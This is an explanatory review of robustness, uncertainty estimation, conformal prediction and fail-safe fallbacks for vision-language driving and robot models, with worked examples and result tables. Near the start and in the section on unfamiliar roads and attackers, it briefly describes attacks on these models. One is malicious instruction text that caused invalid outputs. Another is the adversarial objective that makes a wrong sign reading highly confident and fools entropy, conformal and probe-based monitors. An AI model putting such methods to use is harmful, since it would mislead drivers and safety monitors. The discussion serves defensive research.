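A car can also get missing information from other sensors. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gave a VLM camera images along with lidar and radar readings drawn as pictures seen from above. Before each test, the researchers adapted the model using 32 samples of the test data. For each sample, the model planned a path from the camera alone, from lidar alone and from all sensors together, and the researchers trained it to reproduce the path to which it gave the highest probability.

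The next table gives the error of the planned paths in metres, followed by the share of paths that would have hit something. Results for bad conditions are averages over three strengths of simulated damage.

| Condition | Camera only | With lidar and radar | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.43 m / 0.18% | 0.39 m / 0.14% | 0.39 m / 0.14% |
| Fog | 0.62 m / 0.29% | 0.41 m / 0.17% | 0.44 m / 0.14% |
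| Snow | 0.49 m / 0.21% | 0.42 m / 0.17% | 0.44 m / 0.13% |
| Darkness | 0.65 m / 0.31% | 0.57 m / 0.25% | 0.50 m / 0.19% |

The extra sensors clearly reduced the path error in fog. The collision rates are harder to compare because a difference of 0.03 percentage points is fewer than two of the 5,689 frames in each test run. Adaptation lowered the collision rate for all three kinds of damage shown, but slightly increased the path error in fog and snow.

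The additional sensors did not fully protect the model in the dark, even though lidar works normally there and the researchers left its readings intact. Before adaptation, the error of the model with all the sensors rose from 0.39 to 0.91 metres in the darkest images, and its collision rate rose from 0.14% to 0.46%. The model evidently still depended heavily on the camera. Reading the additional sensors also increased running time by 28%, while the adaptation was done beforehand and did not slow the model on the road.

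Liao and colleagues didn't test attacked images, so their results don't show whether this method would resist a patch. Lidar might reveal a pedestrian whom a patch had made the VLM overlook, but it would help little with a printed digit under a grey square. Adaptation could also make things worse, because it treats the most probable path as the right one, and a successful attack can make a wrong answer highly probable.

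The researchers did test malicious text, but they put it in the model's written instructions, not in the camera's view. It caused 2,916 invalid outputs in 5,689 attempts before adaptation and 32 afterwards. But the adaptation used samples from the same test data, and the attack used one standard phrase at different positions in the instructions. The model may have learned to ignore that phrase without becoming better at resisting a new one.

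## Whether the model knows when it cannot see: tests of confidence and uncertainty

A greyed-out patch, glare or mud on the lens should make a model less confident about what a sign says. A planner can slow the car when the model's confidence is low, but it can't tell a wrong answer given with 95% confidence from a right one.

### Uncertainty in the scene and in the model

When a van hides the first digit of a speed limit sign, that digit is not in the picture, so no amount of training will recover it. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. A model may also be unable to interpret a foreign sign in full view if its training data included no signs like it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) describes as how poorly the training data support a situation. Developers can reduce it by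 adding relevant examples.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the standard way to separate the two. For an output a, an input x and training data D,

Var(a | x, D) = E_θ[Var(a | x, θ)] + Var_θ[E(a | x, θ)].

Here θ is a set of network weights, and E_θ and Var_θ are the mean and variance over the sets of weights that the training data make plausible. The first term is the aleatoric part, the spread within each network's predictions, and the second is the epistemic part, the disagreement between networks.

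Suppose the output is a speed limit. With the first digit hidden and the odds used earlier (60% for 30, 30% for 20 and 10% for 40), every well-trained network would give a mean of 28 and a variance of 36. The networks agree, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. With an unfamiliar sign, half of the networks might be certain that the limit is 20 and the other half that it is 40. Their disagreement has a variance of 100, all of it epistemic. More training could reduce this disagreement, but not the uncertainty caused by the hidden digit.

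### Three measures of confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. Evaluators sort N answers into groups by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, and the other two terms are averages within that group.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, looks at each answer separately:

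Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

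Imagine two models that each answer the same ten questions, with six right and four wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each right answer | 60% | 95% |
| Confidence in each wrong answer | 60% | 75% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.33 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Models A and B have nearly the same Brier score. Model A is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence does not indicate which four answers are wrong. Although Model B is badly overconfident, flagging every answer with confidence below 85% would catch all its mistakes.

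A developer could repair model B afterwards by replacing each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level. This wouldn't help with model A, because it gives every answer the same confidence. A planner that weights the harm from each mistake by its probability needs good calibration, while an alarm needs a high AUROC.

### Five models with a damaged view

Mammen and colleagues used these measures on five open models: the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the small DriveFusionQA-4B, which its developers had fine-tuned for driving questions, and Alpamayo 1.5. Each model answered questions about clean images and about copies with simulated glare, fog, motion blur or a partly blocked lens. The questions came from DrivingVQA, which is the set of driving theory questions, and three other sets. NuScenes-QA-mini has 1,117 questions about objects seen by several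 cameras, STRIDE-QA Bench asks for quantities such as distances and headings, and Open Spatial Reasoning has 50 questions about the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

Glare did the most damage on NuScenes-QA-mini. The table gives results in percent for clean images and for images with glare.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
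| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 51.7 → 55.2 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 61.6 → 54.9 |

Glare cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by almost a third but apparently didn't lower its confidence. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 91.6% for Qwen on clean images and 92.9% with glare. The Brier scores fit this estimate. If Qwen had given every clean image a confidence of 91.6%, it would have scored 48.9, and it actually scored 47.5. For Gemma4-E4B, adding accuracy and ECE gives about 93%, with or without glare.

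Alpamayo 1.5 had the best accuracy and the lowest ECE in both conditions, but its AUROC on clean images was close to chance, so it resembled model A. Blocking part of the lens cut its accuracy to 43.6% but raised its AUROC to 60.5. With the lens partly blocked, the other four models either lost less than two points of accuracy or gained slightly.

On DrivingVQA, no kind of damage lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. AUROC stayed between 48.7 and 57.3 for all models and conditions. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move an AUROC three or four points from 50, and only Alpamayo 1.5 was clearly above that range in every condition. The steady accuracy alone does not show that the models are robust, because they answered only about half of the questions correctly and their uncertainty scores barely separated the right answers from the wrong ones. The steady accuracy may also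 reflect their language priors.

On STRIDE-QA Bench, LLaVA-OneVision-7B had an AUROC of 34 to 41, well below chance, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. DriveFusionQA-4B's Brier scores on this benchmark, 17 to 18, were the lowest in the study, although it answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. A model that is nearly always wrong can get a good Brier score if its confidence is fairly low. The Open Spatial Reasoning results are too noisy to interpret because each question is worth two points.

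The AUROC figures measure how well an uncertainty score called VAUQ separates right answers from wrong ones. VAUQ combines the spread of the model's answer probabilities with an estimate of how much the important parts of the image contributed to the answer. Another score might do better with the same models.

### Enhancing the image

Mammen and colleagues also tried Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), which uses the model's own attention to emphasise the parts of the image that seem relevant. It needs no extra training.

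Alpamayo 1.5 showed the largest consistent gains. VEA raised its accuracy by 6.7 to 7.8 points on DrivingVQA and by 3.2 to 8.5 on NuScenes-QA-mini, but lowered it by 1.3 to 4.1 on STRIDE-QA Bench. The researchers attribute the loss to questions that depend on movement, since VEA adds no information about movement. LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost 1.2 to 4.0 points on NuScenes-QA-mini.

On DrivingVQA, VEA raised Alpamayo 1.5's score by 7.4 points with clean images and 7.6 with a blocked lens. VEA seems to help the model use whatever image it receives. If it worked by repairing damage, the gain should have been much larger with the blocked lens.

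VEA raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy on DrivingVQA but worsened its AUROC, ECE and Brier score. For DriveFusionQA-4B, accuracy changed little and the confidence measures generally improved. A developer who adopted VEA for its accuracy would therefore have to recalibrate any confidence-based alarm. VEA usually takes less than a second per question, but it takes about three seconds for DriveFusionQA-4B on STRIDE-QA Bench, which is too slow for driving.

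### Where an uncertainty estimate comes from

The cheapest estimate uses the probabilities that the model already computes for each token. Their spread is the entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over the possible tokens v. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1% for three speed limits give an entropy of 0.15, and 60%, 30% and 10% give 0.90. In a written answer, entropy also rises when the model merely wavers between "stop" and "halt", which mean the same thing.

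A developer can instead run the model several times with some randomness and measure how much the answers differ. If the model has learned the right odds for the hidden digit, ten runs would give roughly six 30s, three 20s and one 40. However, all the runs use the same weights, so they may agree on a wrong answer to an unfamiliar scene. Asking the model how sure it is takes even less computation, but its stated confidence can differ from the confidence estimated from its internal states. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), a study of two models with degraded images, makes that contrast in its title.

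Ensembles are better suited to epistemic uncertainty. A developer trains several models separately and treats disagreement between them as a warning, but must train and run all of them. Lee and Har approximate this with a single model by adding small random changes to its weights. In simulated robot tasks with altered positions, objects or surroundings, five of these altered versions predicted failures with an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for five random runs of the unchanged model. On a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup of an unfamiliar colour, their method scored 0.862, but a simpler detector of unfamiliar inputs scored 0.948.

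A developer can also alter the input, for example by cropping the image slightly or changing its brightness, and check whether the answer stays the same. This can expose an answer that depends on an irrelevant detail. The test would miss a model that answers "30" regardless of what the image shows, because its answer would never change.

Keller and colleagues score how unfamiliar a scene is by comparing the model's internal representation of it with those of its training examples. In robot tests, the score performed about as well as a two-model ensemble and was up to 50 times faster to compute. Scoring the camera image, the instruction and the robot's own position separately can also show which of them is unfamiliar. But unfamiliar scenes don't always cause failures, and a car that raised an alarm at every new building would be of little use.

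A probe is a small network trained on recorded successes and failures to predict failure from the main model's internal states. *SAFE* (2025) tested probes on robot arms doing tasks such as moving pots and closing drawers. The table gives AUROC, in percent, on tasks the probe had not trained on. OpenVLA, π0 and a variant called π0-FAST ran in the LIBERO simulator, and a reproduction of π0 ran in another simulator, SimplerEnv.

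| Failure score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least probable token | 53.8 | 69.4 | – | – |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 65.4 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 67.9 |
| Distance from earlier successes and failures | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| SAFE probe | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 |

The probe had the best average, at 78.0, but not the best result for every model. It added less than a millisecond per step, whereas sampling ten actions took 1.5 to 2.2 times as long as sampling one. For a car, the main difficulty would be the training data, because a probe needs examples of failure. Developers could collect many of these in simulation, but the probe might then learn signs of failure that don't carry over to real roads.

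AUROC also doesn't measure whether the warning came in time. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, marked the moment when each failed robot run went wrong and counted only alarms raised by then. Their measure gives 100% to a perfect detector and at most 20% to one that raises alarms at random. On unfamiliar tasks, one version of the SAFE probe scored between 25% and 51%. Their own probe, trained only on the part of each failed run before the mistake, scored between 26% and 48%. It beat the SAFE probe in most settings, and its lead was larger on less familiar tasks. Both probes still missed many failures until it was too late.

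### Brief spikes

A driving model produces a new estimate many times a minute, so a monitor also has to combine these estimates. Tang, Wang and colleagues (*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, 2026) found that the usual method, averaging token entropy over a whole run, can hide the critical moments. They too tested robot arms, using OpenVLA in LIBERO.

Suppose a failed run has 500 steps, with an entropy of 1.0 during 50 consecutive critical steps and 0.2 during the rest. Its average is 0.28. A successful run of the same length has an entropy of 0.3 throughout, apart from one harmless step at 2.0, so its average is just over 0.30. The average makes the successful run look more uncertain. So does the highest single value, which is 2.0 for the successful run and 1.0 for the failed one. But the highest average over any 50 consecutive steps is 1.0 for the failed run and 0.33 for the successful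 one, which correctly ranks the failed run as more uncertain.

On LIBERO's set of ten long tasks, averaging over the run gave an AUROC of 0.468, slightly worse than chance, and the highest average within a sliding window gave 0.699. Tang and colleagues report that the single highest value did worse than the average. They then gave more weight to moments when the arm's movements reversed direction and to the parts of the movement that best predicted failure, such as the gripper. This raised the AUROC to 0.838 when they tuned the settings on other runs of the same ten tasks, but only to 0.715 when they tuned them on a different set of tasks.

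The best windows lasted between 2.5 and 4.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 to 63 metres. A driving monitor would probably need a shorter window, but shorter windows were more sensitive to harmless noise in these tests. The weights for the gripper don't apply to a car, although a planned path that keeps switching between left and right might be a comparable sign of trouble.

### Conformal prediction

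None of these scores comes with a threshold for how much uncertainty should trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction uses data to set that threshold, and it replaces a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure and then adapts it to driving.

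A developer sets aside n labelled examples and gives each one the score

r = 1 − p(right label | image),

which is high when the model gave the right label a low probability. For a permitted error rate α, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, with

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image, the set contains every label y for which 1 − p(y | image) ≤ q.

With 19 images of speed limit signs and an error rate of 10%, k is (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every limit to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

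| View of the sign | 20 | 30 | 40 | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2% | 97% | 1% | {30} |
| First digit hidden | 30% | 60% | 10% | {20, 30} |
| Hardly visible | 33% | 35% | 32% | {20, 30, 40} |

The guarantee holds however accurate the model is. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the right label. This argument assumes exchangeability, which *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines as the requirement that shuffling the examples leaves their joint probability unchanged.

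With a poor model, the sets become large. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) points out that the guarantee alone doesn't keep them small. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice test with four options, where a set containing all four is always correct but doesn't narrow down the answer. A large set can still be a useful signal. In KnowNo, a robot planning method described in *ENCP* (2026), the robot asks a person for help depending on the size of the set. A car could respond to a large set by slowing down.

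Low error rates need a lot of data. With 19 examples and an error rate of 1%, k would be 20, more than the number of scores, so the set would have to include every label. A useful threshold requires at least 1/α − 1 examples, which is 99 for an error rate of 1% and 999,999 for one in a million.

The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If 90% of images are clear and 10% are foggy, the set can contain the right label for 95% of the clear images but only 45% of the foggy ones and still reach 90% overall. Developers can set a separate threshold for each label or condition, but each threshold needs enough examples of its own.

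### A driving test with new scenarios

Marques and colleagues tested whether a VLM could warn of a collision before a car followed its planned path. They drew the path on the front camera image in CARLA and asked Qwen3-VL-8B or Cosmos-Reason2-8B, a model from NVIDIA, whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. The scenarios involved sudden braking, pedestrians on the road and walls. The 15,321 test images came from scenarios they had not used for calibration.

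They also trained a simple probe on the VLM's internal state and used the probe's estimate of danger instead of the VLM's answer. They then used conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold, allowing a missed-collision rate of up to 10%. The final version gave more weight to calibration images that resembled the current scene.

| Monitor | Qwen: unsafe paths flagged | Qwen: safe paths flagged | Cosmos: unsafe paths flagged | Cosmos: safe paths flagged |
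|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Probe, one threshold per label | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Probe, thresholds adapted to the scene | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |
| VLM's own probabilities, adapted thresholds | 99.2% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |

The ordinary conformal thresholds should have flagged 90% of unsafe paths but flagged only 77.5% and 80.5%, because the test scenarios differed from the calibration scenarios. Adapting the thresholds to the scene brought the figures close to the target but also flagged about half of the safe paths. Lowering a fixed threshold would also catch more unsafe paths and raise more false alarms, and these results don't show whether the adapted method raises fewer false alarms for the same share of unsafe paths caught.

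The last row shows that the monitor depended heavily on the probe. When the researchers used the VLM's own probabilities instead, the monitor flagged nearly everything. Conformal prediction only set the threshold for flagging. Qwen's internal state evidently contained information about danger that was missing from its answer, and the probe could extract it after training on labelled collisions.

Only about a quarter of the alarms from the Qwen monitor with adapted thresholds were correct, even though unsafe paths made up 16% of the test images. If one path in 1,000 were unsafe, which is still far more than in ordinary driving, fewer than one alarm in 500 would be correct. The researchers measured alarms without letting them stop the car, so the test doesn't show how many collisions the monitor would have prevented or how often it would have blocked traffic.

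### Unfamiliar roads and attackers

The rank argument fails when the new image doesn't come from the same source as the calibration images. Suppose a developer calibrates a sign reader on dry, overcast days, and the car then drives into low sun. If the model behaved like Qwen3.5-9B in glare, its probabilities would stay high while its accuracy fell. The sets would stay small but contain the right label much less often than the guaranteed rate, and nothing in the output would show it.

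Podolinsky and colleagues measured this failure with robots, using an ordinary conformal threshold to limit false alarms. The actual rate stayed within the limit in 57% to 71% of test runs on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. The drop on unfamiliar tasks is the real failure. The result for familiar tasks doesn't contradict the guarantee, which is an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set can be above or below the limit.

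Their own method limits both false alarms and late or missed detections, and gives no threshold when the calibration data can't support the requested limits. It gave none in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the limits. When it did give a threshold, both limits held on familiar tasks, but the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of runs on unfamiliar tasks. *SAFE* and the study by Lee and Har also calibrate their alarms on successful runs, which limits false alarms but does not guarantee a limit on missed failures.

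*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports a similar problem in image classification, where the standard method missed its 95% target in many of 100 test environments with different mixtures of images. An adaptive version met the target in most of them. *ENCP* mentions another remedy, weighting each calibration example by how much more common such inputs have become. If fog appears in 1% of the calibration images and 20% of today's images, each foggy example should count 20 times. This weighting requires an estimate of how common fog is now, and it can't help if the calibration set contains no fog.

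An attacker breaks exchangeability deliberately by searching for an image on which the model fails. The search can also produce high confidence without any extra effort. An attack that aims for a particular wrong answer usually tries to minimise

−log p(wrong answer | altered image),

and the only way to reduce this is to make the wrong answer more probable. If the model ends up giving 97% to a limit of 80 on a sign that says 30, the entropy is low, repeated runs agree and the conformal set contains only 80. Agreement between frames is no proof of a correct answer either, as the patches on advertising panels showed.

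Attackers can also target the confidence a model states. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that attacks on text-only language models increased GPT-4's calibration error in most cases. A probe of the model's internal states might catch some attacks that leave its answer looking certain, but an attacker with access to the probe could search for attacks that also fool it. Adding attacked images to the calibration set would restore the guarantee only if future attackers chose their patterns the same way the developer did.

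## Falling back when the model is unsure: tests of fail-safe designs

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if the car has something safer to do when the estimate is high. Engineers usually assume that nobody can prove a large driving model correct, so they surround it with simpler parts that they can test more thoroughly. The driving model proposes a path several times a second, while a runtime monitor compares the model's uncertainty, or some other warning sign, with a threshold. If the threshold is exceeded, a fallback controller takes over, using a small set of manoeuvres such as slowing down, keeping to the lane and pulling over. It hands control back if the problem passes. Otherwise it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state where it can wait for help.

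A stopped car is not always in a minimal risk condition. It probably is if it's on a wide hard shoulder with its hazard lights flashing, but not if it's on a railway crossing, and robotaxis have stopped in live traffic. The car may need to drive for ten seconds or more to reach a good place to stop, possibly with the same muddy lens that triggered the fallback. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense* that most fail-safe strategies still depend on complete sensor data.

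### What a collision check can and cannot know

Many designs add a collision check that runs whether or not the monitor has raised an alarm. It compares the proposed path with the obstacles that lidar or radar has detected, and overrides the driving model if the path would hit one. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) mentions two examples. TransFuser, a driving network that combines cameras and lidar, brakes when the lidar detects an obstacle. SafetyNet tests each planned path for collisions and physical feasibility, and uses a fallback if the path fails.

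Such a check needs evidence independent of the network's own predictions. UniAD, one of the networks in the adversarial-training tests, can adjust its path using its own predictions of obstacle positions. This adjustment lowered its driving score from 83.4 to 75.2 in a comparison by Sima and colleagues. They attribute the drop to slower progress, but the adjusted paths also avoided at-fault collisions less often (95.4% instead of 97.8%) and stayed on the road less often (86.0% instead of 91.9%). If the network predicts an obstacle in the wrong place, an adjustment based on the same prediction can make the path worse.

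A collision check can miss the danger from a hidden sign just as it can from a false one. Suppose a branch covers a stop sign at an empty junction, and the VLM proposes to continue at 50 km/h. Nothing is in the way, so the check approves the path. A hedge hides the side road until the car is 15 metres from the crossing point, where another vehicle then appears. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds (invented but plausible figures), it needs

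13.9 × 0.2 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) = 18.9 metres

to stop. It would still be moving at about 24 km/h when it reached the crossing point.

A stricter check could assume that every blind corner hides a vehicle. In this example it would limit the car to 44 km/h, the highest speed from which it could stop within 15 metres. That would help even if the car didn't read the sign, but it would also slow the car at junctions hidden by hedges where it has priority. It still wouldn't make the car stop at the line, which the law requires.

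### Rare dangers and frequent alarms

The monitor that Marques and colleagues tested flagged about half of the safe paths, but a far more accurate one could also raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 95% of the dangerous frames and 1% of the safe ones. A million frames would give these results:

| Frames | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 95 |
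| Safe | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 106. At ten frames a second, the car would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

A wet road or an unusual poster that causes one false alarm will probably cause another in the next frame, which limits the benefit of waiting for two flagged frames in a row. If the monitor's errors were independent, waiting would help a great deal. The monitor would catch 90% of the dangers and wrongly flag only 0.01% of the safe cases, so 47% of its alarms would be correct.

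Whether 1 correct alarm in 106 is good enough depends on how the car responds. Responding to every alarm is worthwhile if a correct response prevents more than 105 times the harm that responding to a false alarm causes. Easing off the accelerator could easily meet that condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway might not. A car could therefore slow gently for weak warnings and stop only for strong or persistent ones.

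### Centaur's test of a cautious fallback

Sima and colleagues measured what a cautious fallback does to a planner's overall score. Their planner, Hydra-MDP, uses cameras and lidar to score 8,192 possible four-second paths and chooses the best. It is not a VLM. The benchmark, navtest, contains 12,146 frames from recorded drives. It is an open-loop test, in which software calculates the consequences of each planned path.

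The benchmark gives each path a PDM score,

N × D × (5T + 2C + 5P) / 12,

where every term runs from 0 to 1. N is 0 if the car causes a collision, and D is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. T falls if the car comes within a second of a collision, C measures comfort, and P measures progress. A car that safely stays where it is scores 7/12, or 58%. If it also makes 80% of the possible progress, it scores 92%. If it causes a crash, it scores 0.

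The researchers selected the 20 paths with the best average scores as fallbacks. When the planner's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, they replaced its chosen path with the nearest of these 20. They tried four measures of uncertainty. KL divergence measures disagreement between the planner's separate predictions about collisions, comfort and so on. Full Entropy measures how evenly the planner spreads its scores over 100 candidate paths. Semantic Entropy first groups candidates with similar predicted outcomes, while Cluster Entropy groups them by direction.

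The next table gives their results. The share of frames flagged is calculated from the reported detection rates and accuracies. The last column shows results for briefly retraining the planner instead of using a fallback.

| Uncertainty measure | Failures caught | Frames flagged | Progress with fallback | Score with fallback | Score with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 41.3% | 29% | 9.6 | 63.1 | 91.5 |
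| Full Entropy | 61.7% | 33% | 13.2 | 65.9 | 91.8 |
| Semantic Entropy | 62.5% | 32% | 10.4 | 65.3 | 91.8 |
| Cluster Entropy | 62.8% | 30% | 8.2 | 64.2 | 92.6 |

Without a fallback or retraining, Hydra-MDP scored 90.3, with 86.5 for progress. The fallback therefore lowered the score by at least 24 points with every measure, to only slightly above what a car that never moved would get. It did make the car safer by the benchmark's own scoring. With Cluster Entropy, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4 to 99.7, closing about four fifths of the gap to 100.

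Sima and colleagues conclude that the more failures a detector finds, the lower the score when a fallback is used. According to the paper, Cluster Entropy, the best detector, triggered the fallback most often and scored below Semantic Entropy. But in the full results, KL divergence, the worst detector, had the lowest score, and the detection figures imply that Cluster Entropy flagged slightly fewer frames than the other two entropy measures.

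The size of the loss is also hard to reconcile with the detection results. If the fallback had replaced 30% of the plans, average progress could have fallen by at most 30 points, to about 56. It fell to 8.2, so the fallback must have replaced at least 78% of them. If the fallback's 64.2 applied to 30% of frames and the planner's 90.3 to the rest, the average would be about 82, a much smaller loss. The two experiments may have used different settings. They also seem to count failures differently, because the detection test treats 15.6% of frames as failures with a score of 0, while Hydra-MDP's collision and road scores allow at most 3.8%.

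Part of the loss comes from how caution is scored. Replacing a crash with a safe standstill gains 58 points, while stopping instead of following a good plan that would have scored 92 loses 33, so the fallback raises the average only if more than 36% of alarms are correct. The detection figures imply that 32% of Cluster Entropy's alarms were correct. But most people would consider a crash far more than twice as bad as a needless stop. If it were counted as ten times as bad, the fallback would be worthwhile with only 9% of alarms correct, a threshold Cluster Entropy would easily exceed.

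### Retraining the planner while it drives

Centaur, the system the paper is named after, responds to uncertainty by changing the planner slightly. It sorts the 100 candidate paths into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the predicted scores in each. It then divides each sum by the total to get five shares and computes their entropy, H. H peaks at 1.61 when all five shares are equal. The alarm threshold in the fallback test was half of that, about 0.8. Centaur calculates how each of the planner's adjustable weights affects H, averages the results over four recent frames, and moves the weights one small step in the direction that lowers H. It changes only the part of the planner that scores paths, not the part that processes images.

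In one example, the planner first chose a path that turned slightly left, even though other paths in that direction had low scores. After retraining, it chose to go straight, which left more time before a possible collision. Across navtest, Centaur scored 92.6, close to the 94.8 of the human drivers' paths, and lost less than a point on progress.

The researchers also collected 229 difficult frames, and they report that the score on these rose from 56.5 to 74.1. Weighting the scores for the ten types of scene by their number of frames gives a rise from 49 to 69, so the gain is substantial either way. The score in bad weather rose from 35.7 to 60.2. In scenes where the car had to give way, for example to pedestrians, it fell from 71.6 to 59.3, though there were only 11 of those.

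But lower entropy isn't evidence of a better decision. When a van hides the digit on a speed limit sign, the planner should stay uncertain. Retraining it to be more decisive adds no information about the digit and may remove the warning that a monitor needs. Centaur also doesn't help when the planner is confidently wrong. In one failure that Sima and colleagues show, retraining couldn't change a path the planner had strongly preferred from the start.

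Retraining with Semantic Entropy increased the time per frame from the unmodified planner's 244 milliseconds to 312, which adds about a metre of travel at 50 km/h. Retraining only on uncertain frames cut the average to 280 milliseconds, and the planner still scored 91.3. These times come from a data-centre processor, and retraining part of a VLM with billions of weights could take much longer. Sima and colleagues haven't tested Centaur in a closed loop, where a bad adjustment could affect what the planner sees next.

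### Choosing a place to stop in advance

Centaur's 20 fallback paths were the same for every scene. A VLM could instead look for a suitable place to stop, such as an empty lay-by, but a large model may take seconds to answer. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second), a car travels about 28 metres during a two-second query. If it waited for the answer before braking, it would need almost 47 metres to stop, including the braking distance from the junction example.

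FORTRESS, the system presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), avoids this wait by making the slow queries during normal operation. Engineers describe general types of safe place in words, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone or "vacant road shoulders" for a car. A VLM marks matching places in the camera image, and the system converts them to positions in space and stores them. Another model lists possible dangers, such as high temperature or injury to a worker.

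FORTRESS then needs a quick way to recognise these dangers. A text-embedding model turns descriptions into vectors, and the system measures the distance between a description s and a danger f as

distance(s, f) = 1 − cos(E(s), E(f)),

where E gives the vector. It sets a threshold for each danger using descriptions of safe scenes, so that nearly all of these lie beyond the threshold. Anything closer counts as unsafe. For a four-legged robot in a room under construction, "person" and "ladder" were each acceptable, but "person on a ladder" was too close to "worker injury".

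After an alarm, a path planner looks for a route to a stored refuge, avoiding physical obstacles and places the system has marked as unsafe. If it finds none, it tries another refuge. The table gives average times on the drone and the distance a car would cover in each time at 50 km/h.

| Step | When it runs | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding refuges with a VLM | Before an alarm | 5.82 s | 81 m |
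| Listing dangers with Gemini 2.0 Flash | Before an alarm | 3.68 s | 51 m |
| Listing dangers with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before an alarm | 15.65 s | 217 m |
| Checking a place for danger | After an alarm | 0.011 s | 0.15 m |
| Planning the route | After an alarm | 1.28 s | 18 m |

Preparing in advance removes most of the delay, but a car would still travel 18 metres while the system planned its route. The car would need a simpler controller to slow it down in the meantime.

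FORTRESS is the only system here that its developers tested on physical robots, a quadrotor drone and a four-legged robot, though none of its tests involved driving a car. The drone landed on a rooftop garden and avoided roofs with a fire, construction work and parked vehicles. It relied on an external motion-capture system to track its position. The researchers used the four-legged robot only to test whether FORTRESS could recognise danger. In CARLA, they flew a virtual drone over the city and reported success in more than 90% of attempts to plan a safe landing on a roof.

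For cars, the researchers tested only written descriptions of scenes. With its best embedding model, FORTRESS flagged 83% of the dangerous descriptions and 2% of the safe ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, which judged each description directly, flagged 88% of the dangerous ones and 15% of the safe ones, and took 2.7 seconds. FORTRESS's advantage is mainly speed and fewer false alarms, since it missed slightly more dangers. The embedding model that did best on cars averaged 90% accuracy across safe and dangerous descriptions, but only 66% on the four-legged robot, where a different model reached 90%. A developer who has to choose a model before deployment might not get the higher accuracy.

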